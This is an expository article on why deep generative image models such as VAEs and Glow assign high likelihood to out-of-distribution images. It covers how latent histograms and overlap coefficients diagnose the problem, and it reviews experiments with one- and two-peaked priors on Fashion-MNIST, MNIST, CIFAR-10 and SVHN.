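# Latent-space overlap as a diagnostic for failures of deep generative models on out-of-distribution inputs

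## Generative models, latent codes and the likelihood paradox

Latent-space overlap is the degree to which a deep generative model encodes unfamiliar images into the same region of latent space as the images it was trained on. Researchers study it because they found in 2018 that some models assign higher likelihood to images from a quite different dataset than to new images like those they were trained on. One way to investigate this failure is to plot the latent codes of both datasets together.

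A generative model is a probability distribution over data with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts these parameters to bring the model's distribution close to the unknown process that produced the training data. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that maximize the average log-probability of the training examples (Kingma and Welling, 2019, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*). A user can then sample new images from the model. Many such models can also compute the likelihood of a given image, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. A density can exceed one, and its absolute size means little on its own, so people mostly compare the log-likelihoods of different images.

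Such comparisons suggest a safety check for classifiers, which are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. One could train a generative model alongside the classifier and refuse to classify any input with low likelihood under that model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to Christopher Bishop's 1994 work. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set and include test images held out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source, in most experiments another image dataset. The check works only if OOD inputs get lower likelihoods than in-distribution ones.

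Many generative models use a latent variable, a vector z that is not part of the data. Such a model draws z from a fixed distribution, the prior, and then turns z into an image. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, so the entries of z are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder maps an image to a vector called its latent code, whose entries are called latent coordinates.

### The variational autoencoder

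*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains two neural networks together. The decoder takes a code z and outputs a distribution over images, p(x|z). For black-and-white images, this can be as simple as one probability per pixel. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent coordinate. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced the image. A single code for the image can be obtained by taking the mean of this distribution or sampling from it. The designer chooses the number of latent coordinates, which is generally far smaller than the number of pixels.

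To find the likelihood of an image exactly, one would have to average p(x|z) over every code that the prior can produce. With a neural network as decoder, that integral has no closed form and no efficient estimator. VAE training maximises a lower bound in its place:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is taken over codes drawn from the encoder's cloud, so the first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct the image from those codes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Here it penalises a cloud for departing from the prior. When both are Gaussian, the penalty for one latent coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). This is 0 for a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and 4.5 for one with mean 3 and variance 1. The penalty therefore pulls the codes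 of training images towards the origin. The reconstruction term counteracts this pull, because a decoder cannot distinguish two images whose clouds coincide.

Kingma and Welling show that the bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true distribution of codes given the image. This gap can vary between images, so a likelihood computed with a VAE is always an approximation.

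### Glow and the change of variables

Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) avoids the approximation. It is a normalizing flow, a model in which a single invertible function f maps images to codes and its inverse maps codes back to images. The mapping is one-to-one and must work without losing information, so the code needs as many entries as the input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has a code with 784 entries, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels has one with 3,072.

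Ordinary neural networks are not invertible, so Glow uses coupling layers, which come from earlier flows. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves. It leaves the second half unchanged and feeds a copy to a neural network, which outputs a scale s and a shift t for every entry of the first half. The layer then multiplies the first half by s and adds t. To invert the layer, one runs the same network on the unchanged half to recover s and t, then subtracts t from the transformed half and divides by s. The network itself is never inverted, so it can be arbitrarily complex. A single coupling layer changes only half of the entries, so Glow puts an invertible mixing of the channels before each one. After enough layers, every entry can influence every other.

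The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

The first term is the log-density of the code z = f(x) under the prior. The second, the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. That factor is the absolute value of the determinant of dz/dx, the matrix that records how much each latent coordinate moves when each pixel value moves. In one dimension, if f doubles every number, so that z = 2x, an interval of length 0.1 around x becomes an interval of length 0.2 around z and contains twice as much of the prior's probability as an interval of the original length would. The density at x is therefore twice the prior density at z, which adds log 2 to the log-density. In a coupling layer, the volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales s, which takes little compute even with thousands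 of entries. A flow can therefore give an image a high likelihood either because its code has high density under the prior or because f stretches space strongly around the image.

### The four datasets

Most of the experiments use two pairs of datasets. The images within each pair have the same format, so a model trained on one dataset accepts images from the other without any change. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built a replacement with the same image size, file format and split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, but with photographs of clothes, shoes and bags from the online retailer Zalando. They inverted the brightness of the photographs so that the items, like the digits, appear light on a dark background.

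The colour pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in 10 classes, 50,000 of them for training (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The classes include dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house-number signs. People can easily tell a sneaker from a handwritten 4, or a horse from a house number, so both pairs look like an easy test.

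### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind ran that test with two Glow models, each small enough for one graphics processor and with a standard Gaussian prior. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, then computed the likelihoods of images from each pair of datasets. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

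| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its held-out test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

In both rows the OOD images have the higher likelihood, by more than one bit per dimension. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a difference of 1.125 bits per pixel adds up to 882 bits, a factor of 2^882 in density. Overfitting cannot explain this order, since even the training images, whose likelihood the optimisation directly increased, score worse than the digits. Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the likelihoods of individual images and found the whole MNIST and SVHN distributions shifted towards higher values, so a few outliers do not explain the averages. The small Glow was a decent model, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.35 for the full-size version.

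Other datasets gave the same result. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

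Nalisnick and colleagues also found the failure outside flows, in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which has no latent code and predicts each pixel of an image from the ones before it. The PixelCNN result means that no explanation based only on latent codes can cover every case. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year.

The effect occurs in only one direction for each pair of datasets. A Glow trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to Fashion-MNIST, and a Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, random noise scores 15.773 bits per dimension, a far lower likelihood than any photograph receives, whereas a uniformly grey image scores 0.589, a higher likelihood than any dataset in the experiment. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore catch noise but miss uniformly grey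 images. With SVHN and CIFAR-10, whether it detected the unfamiliar dataset would depend on which one the model was trained on.

Researchers now call this finding the likelihood paradox. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the name and credits the observation to Nalisnick's group, and Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treats it as an open problem for normalizing flows. The finding looks paradoxical because training only raised the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST images, yet images not used in training received higher likelihoods. There are several competing explanations, from pixel statistics to errors in the fitted model.

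Newer architectures behave the same way as the models from 2018. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the experiment with flow matching, a more recent way to train a flow. Their network learns a velocity for every point and every moment, and moving a sample of Gaussian noise along these velocities turns it into an image. Reversing the motion turns an image into a code of the same size, and the likelihood again combines the code's density under the prior with a term for the change in volume.

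Bomatter and colleagues measured how well this likelihood separates two datasets by the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.105, so the detector scored the house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 image in roughly nine out of ten random pairs. The failure was again one-sided, since swapping the datasets gave an AUROC of 0.980. Celebrity faces tested against a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 0.496, about the same as guessing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, another recent image generator, can also fail badly at this task.

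A likelihood is a single number, so a wrong one reveals little about what went wrong. With a VAE or a flow, we can also examine the code that the model assigns to each image in latent space. Training controls these codes for training images only. In a VAE the divergence penalty keeps them near the prior, and in a flow the term log p(z) rewards codes where the prior is dense. When the training set is Fashion-MNIST, nothing in the objective determines where the code of a handwritten digit from MNIST should fall. If it falls among the codes of sneakers and trousers, its position would not identify the digit as unfamiliar. If it falls well away from them, something other than its position would have to explain the high likelihood.

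Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, examined VAEs and Glow on both pairs of datasets and suspected that the standard Gaussian prior was partly to blame. Their evidence includes histograms of latent coordinates for the training and OOD datasets, overlaid to show where in latent space the misjudged images fall.

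## How latent histograms are made and how overlap is measured

A latent histogram shows the values that one latent coordinate takes across a whole dataset. To compare a training dataset A with an unfamiliar dataset B, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. Train the model on the training images of A.
2. Encode held-out images of A and images of B with the finished model.
3. Pick one latent coordinate.
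4. Draw a histogram of that coordinate for each dataset, both on the same axis.
5. Judge how far the two histograms overlap.

In Kamoi and Kobayashi's main example, A is either sneakers or both sneakers and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, and B is MNIST. None of the steps uses the likelihood, so the plot gives separate information about where the model maps the images on which it fails. This information is limited because each plot for a Glow model shows only one of the 784 latent coordinates.

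### What the histogram plots

For Glow, the histogram plots the latent coordinate itself. Kamoi and Kobayashi left out Glow's usual multi-scale design, which splits off parts of the code at intermediate layers, and mixed the finished code across width, height and channels. They did this to weaken the link between a latent coordinate and a particular place in the image, so a coordinate's index has no obvious visual meaning.

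A latent histogram for a VAE can show either the encoder's means μ or codes sampled from its Gaussians. Kamoi and Kobayashi plotted the means, for a VAE with 50 latent coordinates. A histogram of means is narrower than the prior even when the VAE is working perfectly. The variance of sampled codes across a dataset is the variance of the means plus the average of the encoder's variances σ². If the sampled codes match a standard Gaussian prior, this sum is 1, so a coordinate with an average σ² of 0.3 has means with a variance of 0.7. Means should therefore be compared with other means, not with the prior.

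Histograms of the means can be misleading for some coordinates of a VAE. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes how VAEs typically shut down part of the latent space. In such a coordinate, μ stays close to 0 and σ² close to 1 whatever the image, and the decoder does not use the value. Suppose the means of the training images there have a standard deviation of 0.01 around 0, and the means of the OOD images have the same spread around 0.05. A histogram with its axis fitted to the data will show two peaks that barely overlap. But the encoder's Gaussians, which have these means and a standard deviation of about 1, overlap almost completely, so we can't infer anything about the images from the gap between the peaks.

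A simple test removes such coordinates before the histograms are drawn. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) counts a coordinate as active if the variance of its posterior mean over the training data exceeds 0.01. The coordinate in the example has a variance of 0.0001, so it would be removed.

### Prior, training codes and held-out codes

Step 2 uses held-out images of A, but one could instead compare the codes of B with the prior or with the codes of the training images. If the model were perfect, the choice would hardly matter.

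The prior is the easiest reference because its density is known exactly. *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) starts with the ideal case, in which a perfectly trained flow maps in-distribution images to codes that follow the prior, so one can compare new codes directly with a standard Gaussian. For imperfectly trained flows, it uses the codes of the training images as the reference instead.

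Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, trained VAEs on a coloured version of MNIST, on CelebA and on CIFAR-10, and found that the codes of the training images, taken together, did not match the prior. Such a mismatch can leave "holes" in latent space, described in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018), where the prior is dense but training codes almost never fall. An OOD image whose code lands in a hole overlaps with the prior but not with the training codes. According to *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023), increasing the weight of the divergence penalty does not close the holes and tends to shut down more coordinates instead.

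*A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) recommends a quick check during training that the codes have mean 0 and variance 1. The check is worth doing, but a model can pass it and still have holes in its latent space. For example, codes split evenly between two narrow peaks near −1 and 1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, but leave a gap at 0, where the prior is densest.

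Using training codes as the reference avoids this problem, but the encoder was fitted to those particular images and may treat new ones somewhat differently. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compared training and validation images for VAEs with 20 latent coordinates and found that the encoder overfits more than the decoder. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) formally defines the same effect, in which the encoder's Gaussian can approximate the true distribution of codes well for a training image and poorly for a test image. The code for a new sneaker may therefore land some distance from the codes for the training sneakers. If the code for a handwritten digit lands equally far away, its position gives no reason to call the digit unfamiliar.

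The comparison therefore needs held-out images, which come from the same source as the training set but are as new to the encoder as the OOD images. Any displacement they show is due to novelty alone, so only the additional displacement in B can be attributed to its images being of a different kind.

The control works only if the held-out images come from the same source, and for SVHN, one of the four standard datasets, they do not. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compares random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features an image classifier extracts from them.

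| Dataset | FID between two training subsets | FID between a training and a test subset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| SVHN, official split | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| SVHN, mixed and split again | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The official SVHN test set is about five times as far from the training set as one part of the training set is from another. A classifier has nearly the same loss on the two sets, which may be why nobody had noticed the difference. But a diffusion model and a VAE trained on the official training set both assigned higher likelihood to the test images than to the images they were trained on. When the authors mixed all the images and split them again, the training images had slightly higher likelihood, as expected. They interpret this to mean that the official test set covers only part of what the training set covers and contains a larger share of easy images.

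FID compares classifier features, so the shift in latent codes could be larger or smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, if a model were trained on SVHN and the codes of the official test images were plotted against those of the training images, any gap would be between two sets of house numbers. A researcher who had plotted only training codes and CIFAR-10 codes could not tell how much of the gap between them came from this kind of difference within a dataset. Mixing the official sets and splitting them at random fixes the control. When SVHN is B, as in most of these experiments, it is at least worth reporting which of its sets the images came from. Kamoi and Kobayashi's captions for their latent histograms name only the datasets, whereas the caption for their likelihood plots specifies test data for Fashion-MNIST.

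### The overlap coefficient

Kamoi and Kobayashi judged overlap by eye and reported it in words. They write of a "large overlap" between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under a unimodal prior, and of codes that lie "near" the in-distribution areas when SVHN meets a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a bimodal prior. It is hard to know what to make of "near". Statisticians have had a number for this since the work of Gini and Livada and of Weitzman, whom *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* credits with the idea. It is the area that lies under both density curves. For densities p and q of one latent coordinate z,

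overlap = ∫ min(p(z), q(z)) dz.

The value is 0 when the two densities do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022) use the same definition in *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* and note that it equals 1 minus the total variation distance, ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz. This follows because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their absolute difference. The average of the two densities integrates to 1, and half their absolute difference integrates to the total variation distance.

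Half the overlap coefficient is also the lowest possible error rate when guessing from one latent coordinate whether an image came from A or B, if both are equally likely. The best guess is the dataset with the higher density at that coordinate's value.

If two Gaussians have variance 1 and means a distance D apart, their curves cross halfway between the means. The shared area consists of one tail from each curve, and each tail starts D/2 from its own mean. The overlap is therefore 2Φ(−D/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

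| Distance between the means, D | Overlap | Error rate of the best guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1% |

Jiang and colleagues drew latent histograms for a flow called RealNVP, which they trained on points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. They encoded held-out points from the same Gaussian and OOD points from Gaussians centred at (1, 1) and (5, 5). In each coordinate of the original data, the nearer Gaussian has an overlap of 0.62 with the training distribution, even though their means are one standard deviation apart, and the farther one has an overlap of 0.01. In latent space, the OOD codes were also distinct from both the training and the held-out codes, more clearly so for the farther Gaussian. The procedure can therefore recover a known difference, at least in two dimensions.

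The formula requires equal spreads. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, tested it on simulated samples and found it biased when one population had five times the standard deviation of the other. Real latent codes may not have equal spreads, so estimating the shared area from the data is safer.

The overlap of two histograms is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two datasets' shares. If held-out A puts 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent of its codes into four bins, and B puts 0, 10, 40 and 50 per cent into the same bins, the overlap is 0 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.60. The calculation uses shares instead of counts because datasets differ in size. SVHN has more than twice as many test images as CIFAR-10, so its histogram of counts would be much taller even if the codes had the same distribution. *Statistical Inference* (2016) gives the usual remedy of making the area of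 each column equal to the proportion of the data in its bin, so that every histogram has a total area of 1.

### Bins and sample size

Bin width affects both the plot's appearance and the measured overlap. Merging two neighbouring bins can raise the sum of the smaller shares but never lower it. Wide bins therefore overstate overlap, and a single bin always gives an overlap of 1. Very narrow bins understate it, and the measured overlap approaches 0 when hardly any bin contains images from both datasets.

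*Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021) shows that changing the number of bins can change a histogram's apparent shape. One sample looked almost uniform with 6 bins and skewed to the right with 7. With 8 bins the skew disappeared, and with 9 a gap appeared in the middle. A smoothed density curve suggested a roughly normal shape. The gap is the main concern for latent histograms, because readers look for gaps as a sign of separation.

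Standard rules for choosing the number of bins are not enough, because they rest on assumptions about the data. *OSCAR* (2022) points out that Sturges' rule, one of the best known, assumes a single Gaussian peak. For 10,000 values, it gives 15 bins. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's VAE with a bimodal prior, the peaks lie at −75 and 75, each with a standard deviation of 1. Fifteen bins across that range would each be about ten units wide, so a whole peak fits into one bin. A cluster of OOD codes at 70, five standard deviations from the nearest peak, could fall into the same bin as that peak and seem to overlap with it completely, although the true overlap would be 0.01. Bins should be narrow compared with a single peak, whatever the length of the axis.

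*Color-Name Aware Optimization to Enhance the Perception of Transparent Overlapped Charts* (2024) reviews experiments on how well people read histograms. In some, accuracy levelled off at around 20 bins, and in others the number of bins strongly affected whether people noticed gaps and outliers. When two translucent histograms overlap, their colours blend into a third that belongs to neither dataset. The usual fix is to draw a smooth density curve over each histogram. The bandwidth of these curves determines how much they smooth the data, and it also affects the overlap calculated from them.

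Small samples can make the estimated overlap too low, even with well-chosen bins. An overlap coefficient cannot exceed 1, so when two datasets have the same distribution, random differences between the samples can only lower the estimate. With 50 equally filled bins and 10,000 images in each dataset, the expected overlap is about 0.96. With 100 images in each, it is only about 0.6, which could be mistaken for a real difference. Perugini and colleagues found that an estimate based on smooth curves was also less reliable when the populations truly overlapped. This weakness matters because latent histograms are often used to establish true overlap.

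A useful baseline is the overlap between two random halves of the held-out images of A. This value can replace 1 as the mark of "no difference", provided that all the samples are the same size. In *How do my distributions differ?*, Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar baseline by pooling both datasets and reshuffling the labels, and they develop this into a formal test.

### How the plotted coordinate is chosen

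With hundreds of coordinates to choose from, a researcher could probably find one to illustrate almost any claim. Kamoi and Kobayashi used a different rule to choose coordinates for each kind of prior.

For models with a bimodal prior, they plotted the first latent coordinate. They had placed the prior's two peaks along this coordinate, at −75 and 75 for the VAE and at −50 and 50 for Glow, and centred every other coordinate on zero. During training they assigned the trousers to one peak and the sneakers to the other. They chose the coordinate based on the model's design, not on where the digits fell, so nobody could have used the choice to search for a striking plot.

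Separation is easy to find in this coordinate because nearly all the probability lies within three units of one of the peaks, with a wide empty stretch between them. If a Glow model scattered the digits' codes evenly between −50 and 50, regardless of what the images show, only 6% would fall within three units of a peak. A clear gap in the first coordinate does show that the digits' codes lie apart from those of the clothes, but it is much less clear whether the model has in any sense detected that the digits are unfamiliar.

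A unimodal prior has no such special coordinate, so Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the mean of the MNIST codes in each coordinate and plotted the coordinate whose mean was farthest from zero, the centre of the prior. For the Glow trained only on sneakers, this was the 613th coordinate, and the two datasets still overlapped heavily in it.

This second rule also favours coordinates where the two datasets separate, which in this case strengthens the finding of overlap. A coordinate picked at random might show overlap only because the digits differ from the sneakers in other coordinates, but Kamoi and Kobayashi picked the one where the digits had shifted most. If the codes in every coordinate were Gaussian with variance 1, and those of the sneakers were centred on zero, the chosen coordinate would have the smallest overlap of all 784.

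Real codes need not satisfy those conditions, and the rule can then miss the most revealing coordinate. One reason is that it measures distance from zero, when it should measure distance from the held-out codes. Suppose that in one coordinate the sneakers have a mean of 0.8 and the digits 0.9, and in another the sneakers have a mean of −0.5 and the digits 0.5. The rule picks the first coordinate, but if all the variances are 1, the overlap there is 0.96, compared with 0.62 in the second. Using the difference between the two datasets' means, divided by their standard deviation, would correct this.

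Any rule based on means also ignores spread. Suppose the held-out codes on one coordinate follow a standard Gaussian, and the digits also have a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The overlap is 0.20, because most of the held-out codes lie outside the narrow band that the digits occupy. The rule would instead select a coordinate where the digits had shifted by 0.5 with no change in spread, even though the overlap there is 0.80. It can also miss differences in shape. Calignano and colleagues give the example of a normal and a uniform distribution, both with mean 10, whose samples had an estimated overlap of 0.46.

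A plot of a single latent coordinate cannot show correlation between coordinates. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) displays the latent codes of flows as images, and the edges of an MNIST digit are still recognisable in its code. Because this pattern consists of neighbouring entries varying together, every single-coordinate histogram could look ordinary even when the pattern is present.

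The rule can also make the histogram show a shift that does not exist, because it chooses the coordinate using the same images that the histogram displays. Suppose the codes of B follow the prior exactly, with 784 independent coordinates of variance 1. The mean of n images in any one coordinate still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The largest of 784 such means, ignoring sign, is about 3.4/√n. This is 0.03 for 10,000 images, too small to see in a histogram, but 0.76 for 20 images, which is enough by itself to lower the overlap from 1 to 0.70.

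If Kamoi and Kobayashi used the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images, this kind of selection can hardly have affected their histograms. Any effect would have exaggerated the separation, whereas they reported overlap for the unimodal prior. The risk is greater when someone has only a few dozen odd images from a deployed system and wants to know whether they are separated from ordinary inputs in latent space.

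The remedy is to choose the coordinate using one half of the images and plot the other half. With 20 images and no real difference, the mean of the plotted half varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, and selection no longer pushes it away from zero. Splitting also makes it safe to pick the coordinate with the lowest overlap coefficient on the first half of both datasets and report its overlap on the second half. This more sensitive rule would respond to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. For a VAE with 50 coordinates, an even simpler option is to print all 50 histograms so that readers can see how typical the chosen one is.

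## The experiments with one-peaked and two-peaked priors

Trousers and sneakers look so different that hardly any clothing images fall between them, but a standard Gaussian prior has only one peak. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that this mismatch causes models to map unfamiliar images to high-probability regions of latent space. They trained VAEs and Glow models on these two classes with one-peaked and two-peaked priors, then compared the likelihoods and latent codes of MNIST digits.

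### The topology argument

In a one-dimensional example, the training data are numbers clustered around −3.5 and 3.5, and a flow maps them to codes that follow a standard Gaussian prior. A continuous, invertible map on a line either keeps numbers in order or reverses them, so one cluster has to fill the left half of the Gaussian and the other the right half. The halves meet at 0, where the prior is densest, so the flow maps the number in the middle of the empty gap between the clusters to that code.

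Kamoi and Kobayashi extend this to images by treating a generative model as a map that can bend and stretch a region but cannot tear it. Nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies in one connected region, so a path within that region can join the code of any pair of trousers to the code of any sneaker. Decoding the codes along this path gives a continuous series of images from trousers to a sneaker. If the two classes are separate clusters, some of these images belong to neither class, yet all their codes lie in the likely region. They call this topology mismatch. Under a bimodal prior, any path between the two peaks crosses a region of very low density, so the images in between can have unlikely codes.

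An input whose code has high prior density can still have a low likelihood, because a flow's likelihood also includes a volume term. In the one-dimensional example, the map squeezes the gap into a tiny interval of codes around 0. This makes the volume term strongly negative there, and in a perfect model that term would cancel the high prior density. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) makes a similar point about flows in the plane. Topology does not strictly prevent a flow from mapping a Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, since both have some density everywhere, but the flow has to stretch a thin slice of the Gaussian across the gap, which takes extreme derivatives. *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023) proves that these derivatives grow without limit if the gap is completely empty.

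Trained networks tend to fall short of such extremes. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) fitted a flow with eight coupling layers to several separated clusters and found a thin filament of density joining them. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes the same kind of filament in flow matching. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), a review, concludes that a flow must put some probability into the empty space whenever its prior has fewer peaks than the data. The amount depends on the network and its training, so we cannot tell from topology alone whether it is large enough to matter.

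The argument applies only loosely to a VAE, which is not invertible. Kamoi and Kobayashi also acknowledge that the argument cannot explain other researchers' finding that a model trained on similar images can generate quite dissimilar ones. Still, Kim describes the standard Gaussian as the typical prior for flows even in 2026, so if the single peak is a problem, it affects most flows.

### Two clusters in the plane

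Kamoi and Kobayashi first tested the argument on artificial data. Their training points came from two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−3.5, 0) and (3.5, 0), with variance 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The OOD points came from a Gaussian at the origin, midway between them, with variance 0.01. They trained a flow with four coupling layers, once with a unimodal prior and once with a bimodal one.

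Under the unimodal prior, the mean log-likelihood was −3.25 for in-distribution points and −4.87 for OOD points, even though the two sets hardly overlap. The bimodal prior lowered the OOD mean to −40.11. Contour plots showed a band of fairly high likelihood between the clusters under the unimodal prior, and two separate regions under the bimodal one.

Because the true distribution is known here, we can calculate the log-densities that a perfect model would assign, which Kamoi and Kobayashi do not do. The average would be −3.18 for the in-distribution points and about −13.6 for the OOD points. The flow with the unimodal prior is therefore nearly perfect where there are data, but its log-density in the gap is too high by 8.7 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which makes the density too high by a factor of about 6,000. We would expect this excess from the topology argument. The flow with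 the bimodal prior makes a larger error in the opposite direction, with a log-density in the gap that is too low by more than 26 nats. It is the better detector even though its density estimate in the gap is less accurate. Neither error affects the training loss much, because training points almost never fall in the gap.

In two dimensions, the OOD points still have lower likelihood than the training data, so the likelihood paradox does not yet appear. The order reversed when Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the experiment in ten dimensions, and they concluded that the problem is more serious for high-dimensional data. But the added coordinates can explain the reversal without any change in the gap. In each added coordinate, the training data have variance 1 and the OOD points only 0.01. Points that close to the centre of a Gaussian have a log-density about 0.5 nats higher than typical draws.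 Eight such coordinates add about 4 nats, which would turn the OOD points' deficit of 1.6 nats into a lead of 2.3.

### Trousers, sneakers and digits

For the main experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on only two of Fashion-MNIST's ten classes, trousers and sneakers, because the full dataset would have required many more peaks. Their bimodal prior has two equally weighted peaks. Training does not adjust the prior, so the peaks stay at ±75 for the VAE and ±50 for Glow.

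Kamoi and Kobayashi used the class labels to assign each image to a peak before training, then computed its likelihood during training from that peak alone. The model therefore had to learn to map the two classes to parts of the latent space at least 100 standard deviations apart. For testing, they used the whole mixture and no labels, so a digit could get a high likelihood if the model mapped it near either peak.

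The experiments used a VAE and a Glow model with 32 coupling layers. Both models were trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Each test likelihood for the VAE was approximated with 5,000 sample points.

The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the MNIST digits in nats, so a higher number means the model assigns them a lower likelihood.

| Prior | Training images | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
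| Unimodal | Trousers and sneakers | 1647.76 | 1372.18 |
| Bimodal | Trousers and sneakers | 2821.97 | 2679.89 |
| Unimodal | Trousers only | 1976.73 | 1791.96 |
| Unimodal | Sneakers only | 1578.43 | 1595.10 |

Replacing the unimodal prior with the bimodal one raised the figure by 1174 nats for the VAE and 1308 for Glow. Histograms of the likelihoods show that the digits scored high compared with held-out clothes under the unimodal priors and low under the bimodal ones, so the change of prior worked on this pair of datasets.

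The bottom two rows are controls. Each peak of the bimodal prior has only one class to represent, so the improvement might have come from the simpler task. If so, a model with a unimodal prior trained on one class should do about as well. None did nearly as well, and the VAE trained only on sneakers gave the digits a slightly higher likelihood than the VAE trained on both classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi describe this as somewhat surprising.

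### Distance from the average image

Kamoi and Kobayashi give a second theoretical reason to expect an improvement, based on pixel values. Nalisnick and colleagues had analysed flows whose volume term is the same for every input, and found that such a flow can favour OOD images simply because their pixels vary less. Their calculation approximates the model's log-density by a quadratic around one average image. Kamoi and Kobayashi use one quadratic per peak, each centred on the average of the images that the model generates from that peak. For greyscale images, their result has the form

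mean log p(OOD) − mean log p(in-distribution) ≈ a · (D_in − D_out).

D_out is the squared difference between an OOD image and the average image of its nearest peak, summed over pixels and averaged over images. D_in is the same quantity for in-distribution images, and the positive constant a depends on the network's weights.

With a single peak for both classes, the average image is a blend of trousers and sneakers. Real clothes are far from this blend, which makes D_in large, so digits can be closer to it than clothes are without resembling any item of clothing. With one peak per class, trousers are close to the average pair of trousers, and a digit would have to look like trousers or a sneaker to be as close. When Kamoi and Kobayashi measured these distances for the VAE with a bimodal prior, held-out clothes were closer to their average images than the digits were.

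The single-class models are a problem for this explanation too. A Glow trained only on sneakers also has a tight cluster around one average image, and digits are at least as far from that image as from the nearer of two. If the constant a were similar, the formula would predict a penalty for digits at least as large as under the bimodal prior, but the table shows a much smaller one. The formula also assumes a constant volume term, which neither the VAE nor their version of Glow has. Kamoi and Kobayashi accept that distance from the average image cannot be the only factor, and they look for another in the latent codes.

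### Where the digits' codes fall

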